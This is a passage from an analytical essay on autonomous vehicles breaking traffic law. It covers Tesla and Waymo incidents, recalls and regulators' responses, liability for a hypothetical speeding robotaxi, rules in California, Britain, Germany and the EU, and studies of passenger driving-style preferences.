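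It is also unclear whether the alleged speeding was deliberate. Lambert notes that videos from the service's June 2025 launch in Austin showed cars going over the limit. The speeding is a design choice if Tesla lets its robotaxis exceed posted limits by some margin, as most American drivers do, but a failure if the software failed to detect a sign or a flashing light and kept to the street's ordinary limit. The recorded speeds would help settle this. A car travelling at exactly the ordinary limit probably failed to detect the school zone, while a car exceeding both limits is probably applying a margin.

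A speeding margin copied from drivers would be a particularly bad fit for school zones. Many Americans regard 10 mph over the limit as acceptable. That adds about a third to a car's energy in a crash on a freeway with a 65 mph limit, but more than doubles it in a school zone with a 20 mph limit.

### Waymo's parking tickets

Waymo's cars received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. The fines came to $957,008, according to city data obtained by Eddie Kim for Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). In all of 2024, the cars received 589 tickets.

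About a quarter of the tickets, 2,038, were for stopping in spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. Other common violations were stopping in prohibited spaces, obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bike lanes.

Waymo's weekly tickets rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026. The company had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area in August 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later, the latter according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). Fleet growth therefore explains much of the rise, though perhaps not all of it.

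Herger, a commentator sympathetic to robotaxis, blames the city. San Francisco requires taxis to stop within 12 inches of the kerb and away from bus stops, hydrants, driveways and bike paths. Herger argues that with nearly 500,000 vehicles registered there, a car can rarely find such a spot without making passengers walk too far.

This defence is fair for a brief stop on a crowded street but less convincing where the same thing happens hundreds of times. Waymo's cars received 577 tickets at one address near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at another two blocks away and 288 on one short street in the Financial District. These three places account for 15% of the total. A company that maps its streets in advance could tell its cars not to stop there. That would inconvenience Waymo's customers with a longer walk, whereas a car in a bike lane pushes cyclists into traffic.

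A shortage of kerb space does not explain some of the violations in Austin's records. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* lists 13 tickets for unpaid meters and a $519 fine for occupying a disabled driver's space. Most of the rest were for stopping in tow-away zones. Police also had one car towed after it partly blocked an active railway crossing.

A Waymo spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that the company pays its tickets "like any other driver" and is working to improve where its cars stop. Waymo has not said that it programs its cars to park illegally, but it knows how often this happens because the city sends it consolidated invoices, and it has continued to get tickets. Waymo therefore tolerates illegal parking, at least for now.

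The fines are small, averaging about $115, which at the 2026 rate works out at roughly $14 a week for each car in the Bay Area fleet. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon, told Gazetteer SF that the money "is nothing to Waymo" and that fines will not change its behaviour. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in November 2026 somebody filmed a Waymo driving around San Francisco with a ticket still stuck to its windscreen.

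Years earlier, Google's engineers had more openly and deliberately taught the cars to edge forward at four-way stops, but that assertiveness helps drivers coordinate. Stopping in a bike lane mostly serves the passenger, and the fact that human drivers do it is a poor reason for a fleet to copy it.

### Red lights and wrong-way driving

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or the earlier Beta version. Both are driver-assistance systems.

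NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires. Twenty-three people were injured and nobody died. The table shows what the reports alleged. Some complaints described more than one kind of violation, so the rows overlap.

| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going through a red light, or not staying stopped at one | 18 | 6 | 1 |
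| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then entered the junction while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem. A fault that recurs at one junction looks more like a misread signal than a habit learned from drivers. But NHTSA's document does not give a cause, and a learned habit is hard to rule out in an end-to-end system.

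Because a human is meant to be supervising, the investigation focuses on whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, a letter sent to Tesla in December 2025, NHTSA asked for a timeline of each alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and whether an attentive driver could have prevented the violation or its consequences. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports.

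The letter also includes a request for the monthly miles driven with the system on. Without that figure, the complaints cannot show whether the system runs red lights more often than people do.

Tesla obtained an extension to 23 February 2026 for parts of its answer. A keyword search had left it with 8,313 records to check by hand, according to NHTSA (2026). Tesla said the search returned many unrelated items, so this figure is not a count of violations.

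Electrek reported that the investigation was still at the preliminary stage in March 2026. By then, NHTSA had moved a different Tesla investigation to the next stage, an engineering analysis. According to NHTSA, that investigation concerns the system's performance in glare and other poor visibility, not traffic violations.

Outsiders can tell little about such cases, as a fatal crash in New Jersey shows. In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda, killing the Honda's 82-year-old driver. Local reports did not mention automation. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report in which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged. The match does not explain why neither the system nor the human stopped the car. The failure to stop was also not the kind of rolling stop Tesla had designed, which required the software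 to detect no moving cars nearby.

### School buses and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's failures are easier to attribute because no human was driving. In December 2025 it issued a recall because its cars sometimes stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In explaining the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo mentioned features meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles. If those features made the cars move, the software was following one legitimate rule at the expense of a more important one.

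A similar problem appeared on freeways. In the Phoenix area, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The Washington Times (2026) reported that on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that closed a lane.

Waymo decided on a recall in June. It gave two possible causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second is a ranking error, which a rulebook is meant to expose. A car can have rules to avoid hazards and to stay out of closed lanes, and still drive among road workers if it ranks the two rules wrongly.

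At least eight more incidents occurred after the recall, between 1 October and 6 November, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but a few days later three cars drove into coned-off lanes.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited two incidents. In one, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

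Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that its cars hit nothing there. The department was concerned that the incursions continued despite corrective action. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. After the ban, Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed performance.

### Following a police officer

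The Highway 280 incident involved a "traffic break". In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes how a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass while crews clear debris or a crash ahead. Hogan was confused the first time but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, whereas the Waymo on Highway 280 tried to get past.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals at these junctions.

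Hogan takes these cases as evidence that driving is social as well as rule-based. That is true of waving someone through at a four-way stop, but it poorly describes obeying a police officer at a junction, because traffic law requires drivers to follow the officer over the signal. Prakken found this priority in the Dutch code, and it is equally basic in the United States. The law and ordinary drivers agree on what the car should have done, so Waymo's recall showed a gap in applying the law, not a conflict between law and practice.

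Applying this rule is harder than stating it. In temporal logic, the duty to stay stopped could read:

G( (standing still ∧ officer signals stop) ⇒ (standing still U officer signals go) )

*U* means "until", so the car must stand still until the officer releases it. The Munich stop-sign formula needs no release condition, because it only requires the car to have stood still for long enough. A car built to stop, check and proceed could therefore handle stop signs well but still set off too early in front of an officer or a school bus.

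The formula also doesn't settle what the car should do if it loses sight of the officer, a question Hogan raises. A car that waits for a "go" signal it can no longer see may block the junction indefinitely, but one programmed to treat the officer's absence as permission to go may drive off because a bus has blocked its view. Hogan also asks what should happen if the person waving is not an officer. Recordings of experienced drivers could help the car handle these situations and recognise a traffic break, without changing whose instructions it must obey.

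### What regulators have punished

The toughest response in this record was California's decision to ban Waymo from freeways because its cars kept entering closed lanes after the company had tried to fix the problem. The recalls were milder, since Waymo corrected its cars through software updates and they kept carrying passengers on other roads.

Regulators have responded quickly to deliberate lawbreaking once, over Tesla's rolling stop setting. Tesla gave up the setting ten days after its first recorded meeting with NHTSA about it, although there were no known crashes. The investigation into red lights and wrong-way driving was still preliminary after five months, despite 23 reported injuries. This is probably because regulators can act more easily on a written list of conditions than on a fault with an unknown cause in a system that a human is supposed to supervise. That difference may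 also give companies a reason to prefer learned habits to written ones, since learned habits will be harder for a regulator to prove.

Illegal parking by autonomous vehicles has led to thousands of small fines, but so far there is little sign of pressure strong enough to stop it. The response to speeding by robotaxis falls somewhere in between. Video showed robotaxis exceeding the speed limit in June 2025. NHTSA opened a file 16 months later, but it covers only school zones and may not lead to an investigation.

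None of these penalties was for obeying the law too strictly, although police in California once stopped a Google car for driving too slowly. None was for edging forward to claim a turn, or for crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. A company that wants its cars to copy human drivers in those situations has no ruling for or against doing so.

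## Who is liable, and who may permit a departure from the law

Regulators can recall an autonomous vehicle or ban it from a road, but a pedestrian it injures usually has to bring a legal claim to be compensated. Under principles much older than autonomous vehicles, courts give written traffic law more weight than common practice. This matters to any company deciding which of the two its cars should follow.

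### Offence, negligence and defect

A traffic offence is a breach of a rule that the state punishes, usually with a fine and points on the driver's licence. For some offences, a prosecutor has to prove only what the car did, not what the driver intended. Lawyers call this strict liability, and Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, give speeding as an example. For careless driving, the court instead compares the driving with that of a competent and careful driver.

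To claim compensation for negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The claimant has to prove this only as "more likely than not", while a criminal conviction requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt", so a company could avoid conviction and still have to pay compensation.

How much breaking a traffic rule helps to prove negligence depends on the jurisdiction. In England, a court weighs the breach along with the other evidence. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that they acted as a prudent person "who desired to comply with the law" would have done.

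A product defect claim concerns the car itself, whether or not anyone was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It is also defective if it caused the injury and the maker cannot prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, because precautions that nobody takes may be impractical or too expensive, but it isn't a complete defence. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Common practice is an even weaker defence when it breaks a statute, because the legislature has already set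 the minimum precaution.

### A pedestrian and a car at 36 mph

Suppose an autonomous taxi hits a pedestrian who steps into a street with a 30 mph limit. The taxi was travelling at 36 mph because its planner had learned from recordings that drivers there go up to 36. The speeding is easy to prove, so the dispute in a negligence claim would probably be about whether the extra 6 mph caused the injury. The table is for a car assumed to react in 0.3 seconds and brake at 7 m/s².

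| Distance at which the pedestrian steps out | Car at 30 mph | Car at 36 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Stops | Stops |
| 17 m | Just stops in time | Hits the pedestrian at 21 mph |
| 10 m | Hits the pedestrian at 22 mph | Hits the pedestrian at 31 mph |

At 17 metres, speeding caused the collision. At 10 metres, the car would have hit the pedestrian anyway, but speeding nearly doubled the energy of the impact. At 25 metres, even the speeding car should have stopped, so if it hit someone, the main cause was probably something else, such as late detection. The pedestrian may also have been careless, which would reduce their compensation in both England and California.

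The company could argue that 36 mph is normal, since 43% of cars exceed the limit on British roads of this kind. That might persuade a court to be lenient towards a human driver who had drifted a little over 30, but it is less persuasive for a machine that measures its speed continuously. In a consultation that Reed and colleagues describe, some British organisations similarly called tolerances a legacy of inaccurate speedometers and human inattention.

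The product defect claim looks stronger still. Every car with this software has the same limit, so 36 mph is part of the design. The main benefit of that speed is saving 20 seconds per mile, and the company could have removed the risk by capping the speed at 30. The defence would need evidence that keeping up with traffic prevents more injuries than it causes, and little exists for town streets.

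### What each design leaves as evidence

The same taxi could have reached 36 mph under three different designs, which would leave investigators with different evidence.

| Design | What allowed 36 mph | What investigators could find | The company's likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | A line of code setting the maximum at the posted limit plus 6 mph | The line of code and records of who approved it | The company considered the margin and tested it |
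| Learned limit | A network trained on drivers who went up to 36 mph | The recordings, decisions about filtering them, and test results | Nobody chose 36 mph |
| Priority order | "Keep up with traffic" ranked above "obey the speed limit" | The ranking and a log of which rule gave way | The car gave way to a more important rule |

The defence that nobody chose 36 mph is weak, because the company chose the recordings and decided whether to remove the speeding drivers. It could also have tested how fast the car went in a 30 mph zone, so it either knew about the speeding or has to explain why it didn't run the test. Reed and colleagues point out that automated vehicles record their own speed, so a company can identify every instance of speeding even when no police officer sees it.

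California requires a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. At 36 mph, a car travels about 480 metres in 30 seconds. That is enough to distinguish a car that cruised at 36 mph from one that accelerated briefly to avoid something, but the data won't show why a neural network allowed that speed.

Reed and colleagues note that a system trained on examples cannot justify its actions. This may be a problem both for a manufacturer that has to explain a crash and for an injured person who has to prove negligence without a line of code to point to. A defect claim reduces the injured person's difficulty, because it depends more on what the car did than on who decided it.

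A priority order leaves the clearest record, which could help either side. The order is good evidence of care if the log shows that the car exceeded the speed limit for two seconds to get clear of a skidding lorry, but it is evidence for the claimant if the log shows that the car did so all afternoon to keep up with traffic.

### Does choosing the limit in advance make the breach deliberate?

A company that programs its cars to reach 36 mph when that is above the legal limit has decided to let its whole fleet speed, and had plenty of time to consider that decision, unlike a driver who reaches 36 mph while looking for a house number. The company intended the speeding, even if it didn't intend to hit anyone.

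A company's plan to exceed the limit makes no difference to the offence of speeding, but it matters more in a civil claim. The company would struggle to show that it "desired to comply with the law", as California's rebuttal requires. California courts can also award extra damages as punishment if a defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety, and a written decision to speed would help prove that.

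With a learned limit, the answer probably changes over time. When the cars enter service, the company may not know that they speed. After a month, its logs would contain thousands of trips at 36 mph, so leaving the software unchanged would also be a decision.

Choosing in advance to break a traffic law is not a fault in itself, however. A company also decides in advance that its cars may cross a line to avoid hitting a child. That breach is just as deliberate, but the reason for it is much better, and the law commonly excuses breaches that prevent something worse. A company should therefore record why it permits a departure as well as how large the departure may be.

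### California

The current version of California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which dates from April 2026, requires a manufacturer that wants a permit to certify that its cars are designed to obey the state's Vehicle Code and local ordinances "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of their occupants or other road users. The manufacturer must also certify that it will update the cars by the date any change in traffic law takes effect, which is much easier with written rules than with learned ones.

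The exception would cover a swerve around a child. It is much harder to apply to a standing limit of 36 mph, because a car can nearly always avoid danger without it. A company might argue that matching the traffic is safer in general, but it would have to show that doing so was "necessary". The regulation does not define the word, and the manufacturer is the first to judge its own design.

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The officer records the alleged violation, the time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the car was driving itself. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can leave the notice with the car's registration papers or hand it to a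 company representative at the scene. The manufacturer must send it to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer reports a danger of injury.

After a traffic stop, the department depends on the company to report its own violation. A company that doesn't report it may lose its permit. If the officer issues the notice without stopping the car, the officer must send the department a copy.

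A notice carries no set penalty. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, finds it unclear what the Department of Motor Vehicles will do with the notices. The department said it would investigate each case and decide what the company had to fix, according to The Washington Times (2026). If the company can't fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

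The power to restrict a permit is an improvement, because the department could previously only suspend or revoke one. The Assembly paper reports that the department did so sparingly. When the robotaxi company Cruise had a series of incidents in 2023, the department negotiated with the company, which voluntarily halved its fleet. Now the department can order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a smaller operating area, or require a human in the car.

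San Francisco fines the operators of driverless cars for illegal parking, but the state's notice for driving at 36 mph in a 30 mph zone carries no fine. A human driver would face a fine and, after enough violations, a suspended licence. In *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, DeGeurin (2026) describes human drivers and driverless cars as being in "two different legal realities". Small fines have not stopped Waymo's cars from parking illegally, so the threat to a company's permit matters more, if the department uses it.

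### Britain

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a government minister to decide whether a car can drive itself "safely and legally" before authorising it. "Legally" means with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". This standard allows for occasional infractions, but a car that had learned from real drivers to treat 36 mph as the limit would break a 30 mph limit whenever the road was clear, so it is hard to see how it could pass.

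An infraction occurs when the car does something that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. The assessor must assume that nothing can be proved about that imaginary person's state of mind. Speeding counts because it needs no proof of intention, so arguing that a network learned the limit by itself does not help the company.

Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually expected to be its maker or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. After an infraction, the minister can order the entity to prevent similar ones, compensate people for loss or annoyance, or pay a penalty. Regulations will set the maximum penalty and may tie it to the entity's turnover. An infraction is also grounds for suspending or withdrawing the authorisation. The minister can't impose these orders or penalties on the entity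 if a separate licensed operator's failure was the sole cause of the infraction.

A person in the driver's seat is not guilty of an offence that arises from how the car drives itself. This immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls or leaving the car where it has parked illegally. Civil claims are handled separately, and the insurer normally pays the victim.

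The heaviest penalties are for hiding risks. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds safety information it is required to provide. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of the kind of incident that later kills or seriously injures someone. The company in the 36 mph case might face a financial penalty for the speeding, but people at the company could go to prison if they had concealed the speeding.

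Most of this depends on unfinished rules. The UK Parliament has passed a definition of an infraction, but it was not in force as of 20 July 2026. Ministers cannot authorise any car until both Houses approve a statement of safety principles. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of that statement, published for consultation in June. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

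The act requires the principles to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and the draft sets the minimum at exactly that level. The government regards this as a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard, but the government replied that nobody had defined one and that it could delay the benefits of the technology. The government also rejected a numerical target for now, because early trials will be too small to show whether a car meets it.

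The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition of "careful and competent" for lane-keeping systems, which would have to drive as well as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The first of the ten British principles is that cars should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including speed limits. The tenth, which bears most directly on learning from drivers, is that any driving data used to judge a car's safety should represent drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who "follow traffic rules". A developer could still use recordings to learn how much room to leave a cyclist, but could not use ordinary speeding to argue that 36 mph is safe.

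Under the draft, cars should also minimise harm and behave predictably. The draft doesn't rank these aims against obeying the law, so a company would have to decide what its car does when they conflict.

### Germany, the UN and the EU

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless cars to operate in approved areas. The car must be able to obey traffic rules without help. If it could continue only by breaking one, it must bring itself to a safe state, usually by stopping, and propose a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a person who need not be in the car. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre, but the car must not carry out even an approved manoeuvre if it would endanger anyone.

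This suits a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry, because there is time to ask a supervisor. It would not permit 36 mph in a 30 mph zone, since the car could have continued lawfully at 30. A supervisor has no time to answer in an emergency, so the act also requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority.

In Germany, the keeper of an autonomous car, meaning the person or company that runs it, is liable for crash damage even when not at fault. If the car speeds, there is no human driver to fine. The keeper and the technical supervisor are responsible for their own duties, such as maintaining the car or switching it off when necessary.

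UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to obey the traffic rules of the country they are driving in, and the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles has a similar requirement. Authorities apply these regulations when they approve a vehicle type for sale, and national law determines who is liable for an offence on the road. A broader UN regulation on automated driving would require cars to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In June 2026, the UK government expected that regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

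New EU rules on product liability will matter more to an injured pedestrian. They cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the harm that occurred, a court must presume the product is defective unless the maker proves otherwise. A car designed to exceed speed limits seems to fit that description. The court must also presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, which makes it harder for the maker to benefit from a learned limit that outsiders can't inspect.

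| Place | What the car must do | Who answers if it speeds |
|---|---|---|
| California | Obey traffic law by design, except when necessary for safety | The manufacturer, through a notice with no set fine and a possible loss of its permit |
| Britain, once the act is fully in force | Drive with an acceptably low risk of an infraction | The authorised self-driving entity, through orders, penalties and a possible loss of authorisation |
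| Germany | Obey traffic law, or stop safely and ask a supervisor | No driver to fine; the keeper pays for damage, and keeper and supervisor answer for their own duties |
| UN and EU vehicle approval | Obey the traffic rules of the country | Left to national law |

### Speeding, pavements and crowds

Between 2018 and 2022, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland reviewed the law on self-driving cars. They asked whether such a car should ever exceed the speed limit, mount the pavement or "edge through" pedestrians, meaning creep forward so that people make way. They used these examples to raise the broader question of when a car should be allowed, or even required, to break a rule, according to Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate*.

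The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission received 178 responses. Reed and colleagues reviewed the published ones and found no agreement on speeding. Opponents argued that any tolerance would become the real speed limit, and that a car should not begin a manoeuvre that needs excessive speed. Supporters wanted small margins for particular situations, such as finishing an overtake before an oncoming car arrives or slowing smoothly when the limit drops. One suggestion was to cap each period of speeding at 5 or 10 seconds. Some respondents wanted cars to match faster traffic so that other drivers would be less frustrated, but nobody supported going far above the limit.

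Most safety organisations thought a driverless car should never speed, and the road-safety charity IAM RoadSmart agreed, according to its *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019). RAC members and other motorists generally accepted small tolerances in rare circumstances. Few on either side would have supported the 36 mph taxi, because it routinely exceeds the limit.

Respondents were more willing to let cars mount the pavement. A majority accepted it as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass. Only about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. It makes sense that support fell as the reason changed from safety to convenience, but these figures are a poor measure of public opinion because they come from people and organisations that chose to respond.

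British law excuses driving on some kinds of land away from the road to save a life or meet a similar emergency. However, the Highway Code advises drivers not to mount the kerb to make way for an emergency vehicle. Under the first draft safety principle, a self-driving car should follow that advice, although a small majority of respondents would have let it mount the kerb.

Some developers have argued that a self-driving car should brake for a pedestrian but never swerve if swerving breaks a rule. They compare it to a tram, which nobody expects to leave its tracks. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Programming Cars To Break The Law* rejects this because most drivers would mount the pavement to avoid a child. The comparison is also weak in negligence law, because reasonable care depends on which precautions are available, and a car can often swerve when a tram cannot. It works better as an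 argument for caution about swerving, since a car that swerves may hit somebody who was in no danger before.

Edging through pedestrians is the hardest of the three. People who know a car will always stop for them can hold it up for as long as they like, but a car that keeps moving may injure someone who doesn't notice it or can't get out of the way. IAM RoadSmart thought research might eventually produce design limits for this, though not soon.

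The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission announced their final report in *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022). The report recommended a forum to consider changes to road rules and advise the government, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Summary of Law Commission recommendations*. Recommending a forum instead of settling these questions with a list of exceptions was reasonable given the disagreement, but it left companies without an answer.

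### Breaking a rule to reduce risk

A 2020 expert report for the European Commission went a little further, recommending that automated vehicles should at least not increase physical harm to road users compared with conventional driving. It also recommended considering carefully when they might be allowed to break traffic rules. Three of its authors co-wrote the 2021 paper by Reed and colleagues, which proposes a way to do this.

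Reed and colleagues propose that a car compare the risk of obeying a rule with the risk of breaking it, and break it if that is safer. To make the comparison, the car needs a formula for how bad each outcome is, which they call an ethical goal function. Legislators would set this function after consulting the public and testing it in simulation. An international body could supply the framework, and each country could choose its own values and revise them as evidence accumulated. The car would switch to the local version when it crossed a border.

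Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car. The software estimates a 10% chance of hitting the cyclist if the car brakes in its lane, and a 1% chance of a head-on collision if it crosses the centre line. If a head-on collision counts as five times as bad in the goal function, braking in lane scores 0.10 for expected harm and crossing scores 0.05, so the car crosses. But if the true chance of a head-on collision was 3%, crossing should have scored 0.15 and the car should have stayed in its lane.

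A legislature can decide that a head-on collision is five times as bad, but the 1% estimate has to come from the company's sensors and prediction software. Public control of the goal function would therefore settle only part of the decision. A regulator would also need to check whether outcomes that the software rates at 1% happen about once in a hundred times.

Reed and colleagues also recognise that other people need to predict what a car will do. A car that breaks a rule to reduce one risk may surprise a driver who expected it to comply. This is less of a problem in an emergency, when people expect sudden movements, than in everyday driving.

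Their proposal would not necessarily make cars faster. On a wet evening outside a school, a function that minimised harm would probably set a speed well under 30 mph. It might allow 36 mph briefly to avoid a collision, but hardly as a normal cruising speed.

### Who should write the exceptions

The main objection to letting companies decide when their cars may break traffic law is that they would be writing their own. Individual drivers do this too when they speed, but each choice affects one journey and the driver risks a ticket, whereas a company's choice applies to thousands of cars at once. If regulators knowingly let a company's cars speed, they have in effect raised the speed limit for that company without asking the people who live on the streets where its cars drive.

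Reed and colleagues point out that police and prosecutors often let small breaches go. That leniency makes sense for people, who have lapses of attention. But if a company builds the same leniency into its vehicles, a decision not to punish occasional lapses becomes permission to speed on purpose. Reed and colleagues share this concern, and report that developers they spoke to wanted clear guidance instead of having to decide for themselves when a vehicle may break the law.

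The alternative is to amend the rules for everyone. If 36 mph is reasonable on a particular street, the road authority can raise the limit after hearing from residents. Human drivers would probably speed up too, so the authority would have to accept that risk openly. An authority unwilling to do so needs a good reason to accept the risk for a fleet of autonomous vehicles.

Amending the rules works well for recurring problems. The British Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle when it is safe and necessary, so an autonomous car behind a broken-down lorry doesn't need to copy lawbreakers or rank one rule above another. Other countries could adopt a similar exception, which would also help human drivers.

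The method is slow, and no legislature can list every emergency in advance, so some general exception for safety seems necessary. California's wording is a sensible start, but it would be safer if the company had to report each use of the exception, with the recording and the risks the software had estimated. A regulator could then distinguish a swerve around a child from a habit of driving at 36 mph, and could turn exceptions that repeatedly proved useful into rules for everyone.

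## What passengers, other road users and the public accept

Whoever writes the exceptions to traffic law for driverless cars needs to know what people will accept. That depends partly on whether they are riding in the car, sharing the road with it, or doing neither. A driverless taxi that stops in a bike lane saves its passenger a walk but makes a cyclist swerve around it. Citizens who neither cycle nor take taxis may still vote on whether such taxis should operate.

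### Passengers

Engineers often assume that people want an automated car to drive the way they do themselves. If so, recordings of ordinary drivers would be a good guide to what passengers like, including speeding. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode through parts of it in an automated car that replayed their own driving, another student's, or an aggressive or defensive style recorded by the researchers. The researchers did not tell them which driving was theirs.

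On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, by about a third of a standard deviation. On each task, at least 80% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% misidentified their own style. The evidence for the defensive preference is weaker than its p-value of 0.012 suggests, because the test treated about 60 choices as independent when only 15 people had made them. The preference varied by task, and on one expressway task the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving.

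In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on rural roads in a motion simulator. Ten of the 42 German participants dropped out with motion sickness, so the ratings come from the other 32. Both scales run up to 10.

| Driving style | Comfort | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: gentle, cuts curves less, makes room for oncoming traffic | 8.4 | 8.4 |
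| Always in the centre of the lane | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Replay of the passenger's own driving | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Sporty | 5.8 | 6.6 |

Passengers found the passive style more comfortable than their own driving by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also found it more predictable, although Rezaee and Yadmellat argued that a car should drive like a human partly so that its passengers can predict it. The passive style was human-like too, since it imitated how people take curves and move over for oncoming vehicles. Passengers also found it more comfortable than a car that never left the centre of its lane. The results therefore favour learning from calm drivers over copying each owner.

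A calm driving style seems to matter most near pedestrians. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes an experiment with 32 people. A pedestrian ahead made no difference to their comfort when the car drove calmly, but caused the worst discomfort of the experiment when the car drove more dynamically. Some participants said they trusted the calm car more after it had braked in time.

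None of these experiments had people choose between lawful and unlawful driving. *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023) came closer, because its car kept strictly to the speed limits on a German motorway and never exceeded 130 km/h. The researchers told 42 Mercedes-Benz employees that the car was driving itself, although a safety driver monitored it and sometimes took over. Afterwards, 26 of them named the car's style as the one they wanted, or as one of several they wanted.

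The participants had first driven the same route themselves. Those who drove much like the car rated its comfort at 2.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, and those who drove more aggressively rated it at 1.83, a difference of only about 0.3 standard deviations. Both groups were comfortable. Safety ratings did not depend on how the participants drove. The participants were employees who generally liked technology, so other people may be less patient with such a car.

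Vasile and colleagues also asked the participants to drive the way they thought an automated car should. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), these demonstrations averaged 0.36 and the participants' normal driving 0.38, a difference that could be due to chance. This seems to contradict the finding that people want a calmer car. It would be explained if people cannot demonstrate the style they want as passengers, which Basu and colleagues had warned may be the case.

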